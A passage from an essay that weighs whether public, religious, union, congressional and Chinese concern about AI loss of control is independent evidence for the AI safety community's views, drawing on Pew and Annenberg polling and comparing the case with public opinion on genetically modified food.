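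Their reasons differ. Bannon's circle attacks transhumanism, which Cremer and Kemp identified as a philosophical foundation of existential risk research. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump welcoming AI that helps cure diseases but opposing autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and Christian conservative, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for government testing before release, including tests for loss of control.

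Trade unions' concerns about AI usually start with jobs. The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers, want laws that require a human operator in heavy self-driving vehicles. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went beyond jobs in 2024, when it supported a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. An AI safety group had sponsored the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

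In China, both officials and scientists have raised concerns about losing control of AI. The government's AI safety framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Chinese officials also have a political reason to want control, since they require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line.

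These alliances are good evidence that people do not need to be young, secular or consequentialist to take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that the signatories reached this view independently. The Future of Life Institute wrote the superintelligence statement and collected the signatures, and Western AI safety organisations helped to arrange the Beijing meeting. As with open letters from senior scientists, the signatures can't show how common such views are. Hawley's bill is more persuasive evidence because it put him at odds with his own party's president, and people who sign a statement often don't face that kind of conflict.

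### Where does the worry come from?

Public worry supports the community's judgment only if people reached it independently. One source of the worry is film. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". *The Terminator* came out in 1984, long before the AI safety community existed. Films could have made both the public and the community's members more ready to find an AI takeover plausible, in which case their agreement would add little support.

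The community's advocacy and the warnings of AI company leaders may also have raised public concern. Pew's largest rise in concern, from 38% to 52%, came between December 2022 and August 2023. During those months the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time in that period, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

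Warnings about AI reach people well beyond their original audience. The Washington Stand's *Americans' Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), an article in a conservative Christian publication, opens with chief executives at a 2023 Yale summit who thought AI might destroy humanity within five to ten years. A reader who becomes worried by the article differs greatly from a typical effective altruist but has not independently assessed the risk.

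Annenberg's figures make it hard to attribute general unease about AI to media coverage alone, because heavy users had heard more about AI than non-users but were less likely to expect harm. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 53% had heard at least a moderate amount about it and 54% expected it to harm the country. Among heavy users, 91% had heard that much and 29% expected harm. However, people who like AI may choose to use it more, and the question didn't mention extinction.

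Even worry that people reached independently might be mistaken. In 2014 Pew Research Center found that 88% of scientists in a large American scientific association, but only 37% of the public, thought genetically modified food was safe to eat. The public's opposition also crossed party lines, but few scientists would count that as evidence that the food was dangerous. Ordinary people know something relevant to some of the dangers of AI, such as how their employers are likely to use it. They know much less about whether a future system could escape human control, so a poll on that question is better evidence of what voters will support than of what will happen.
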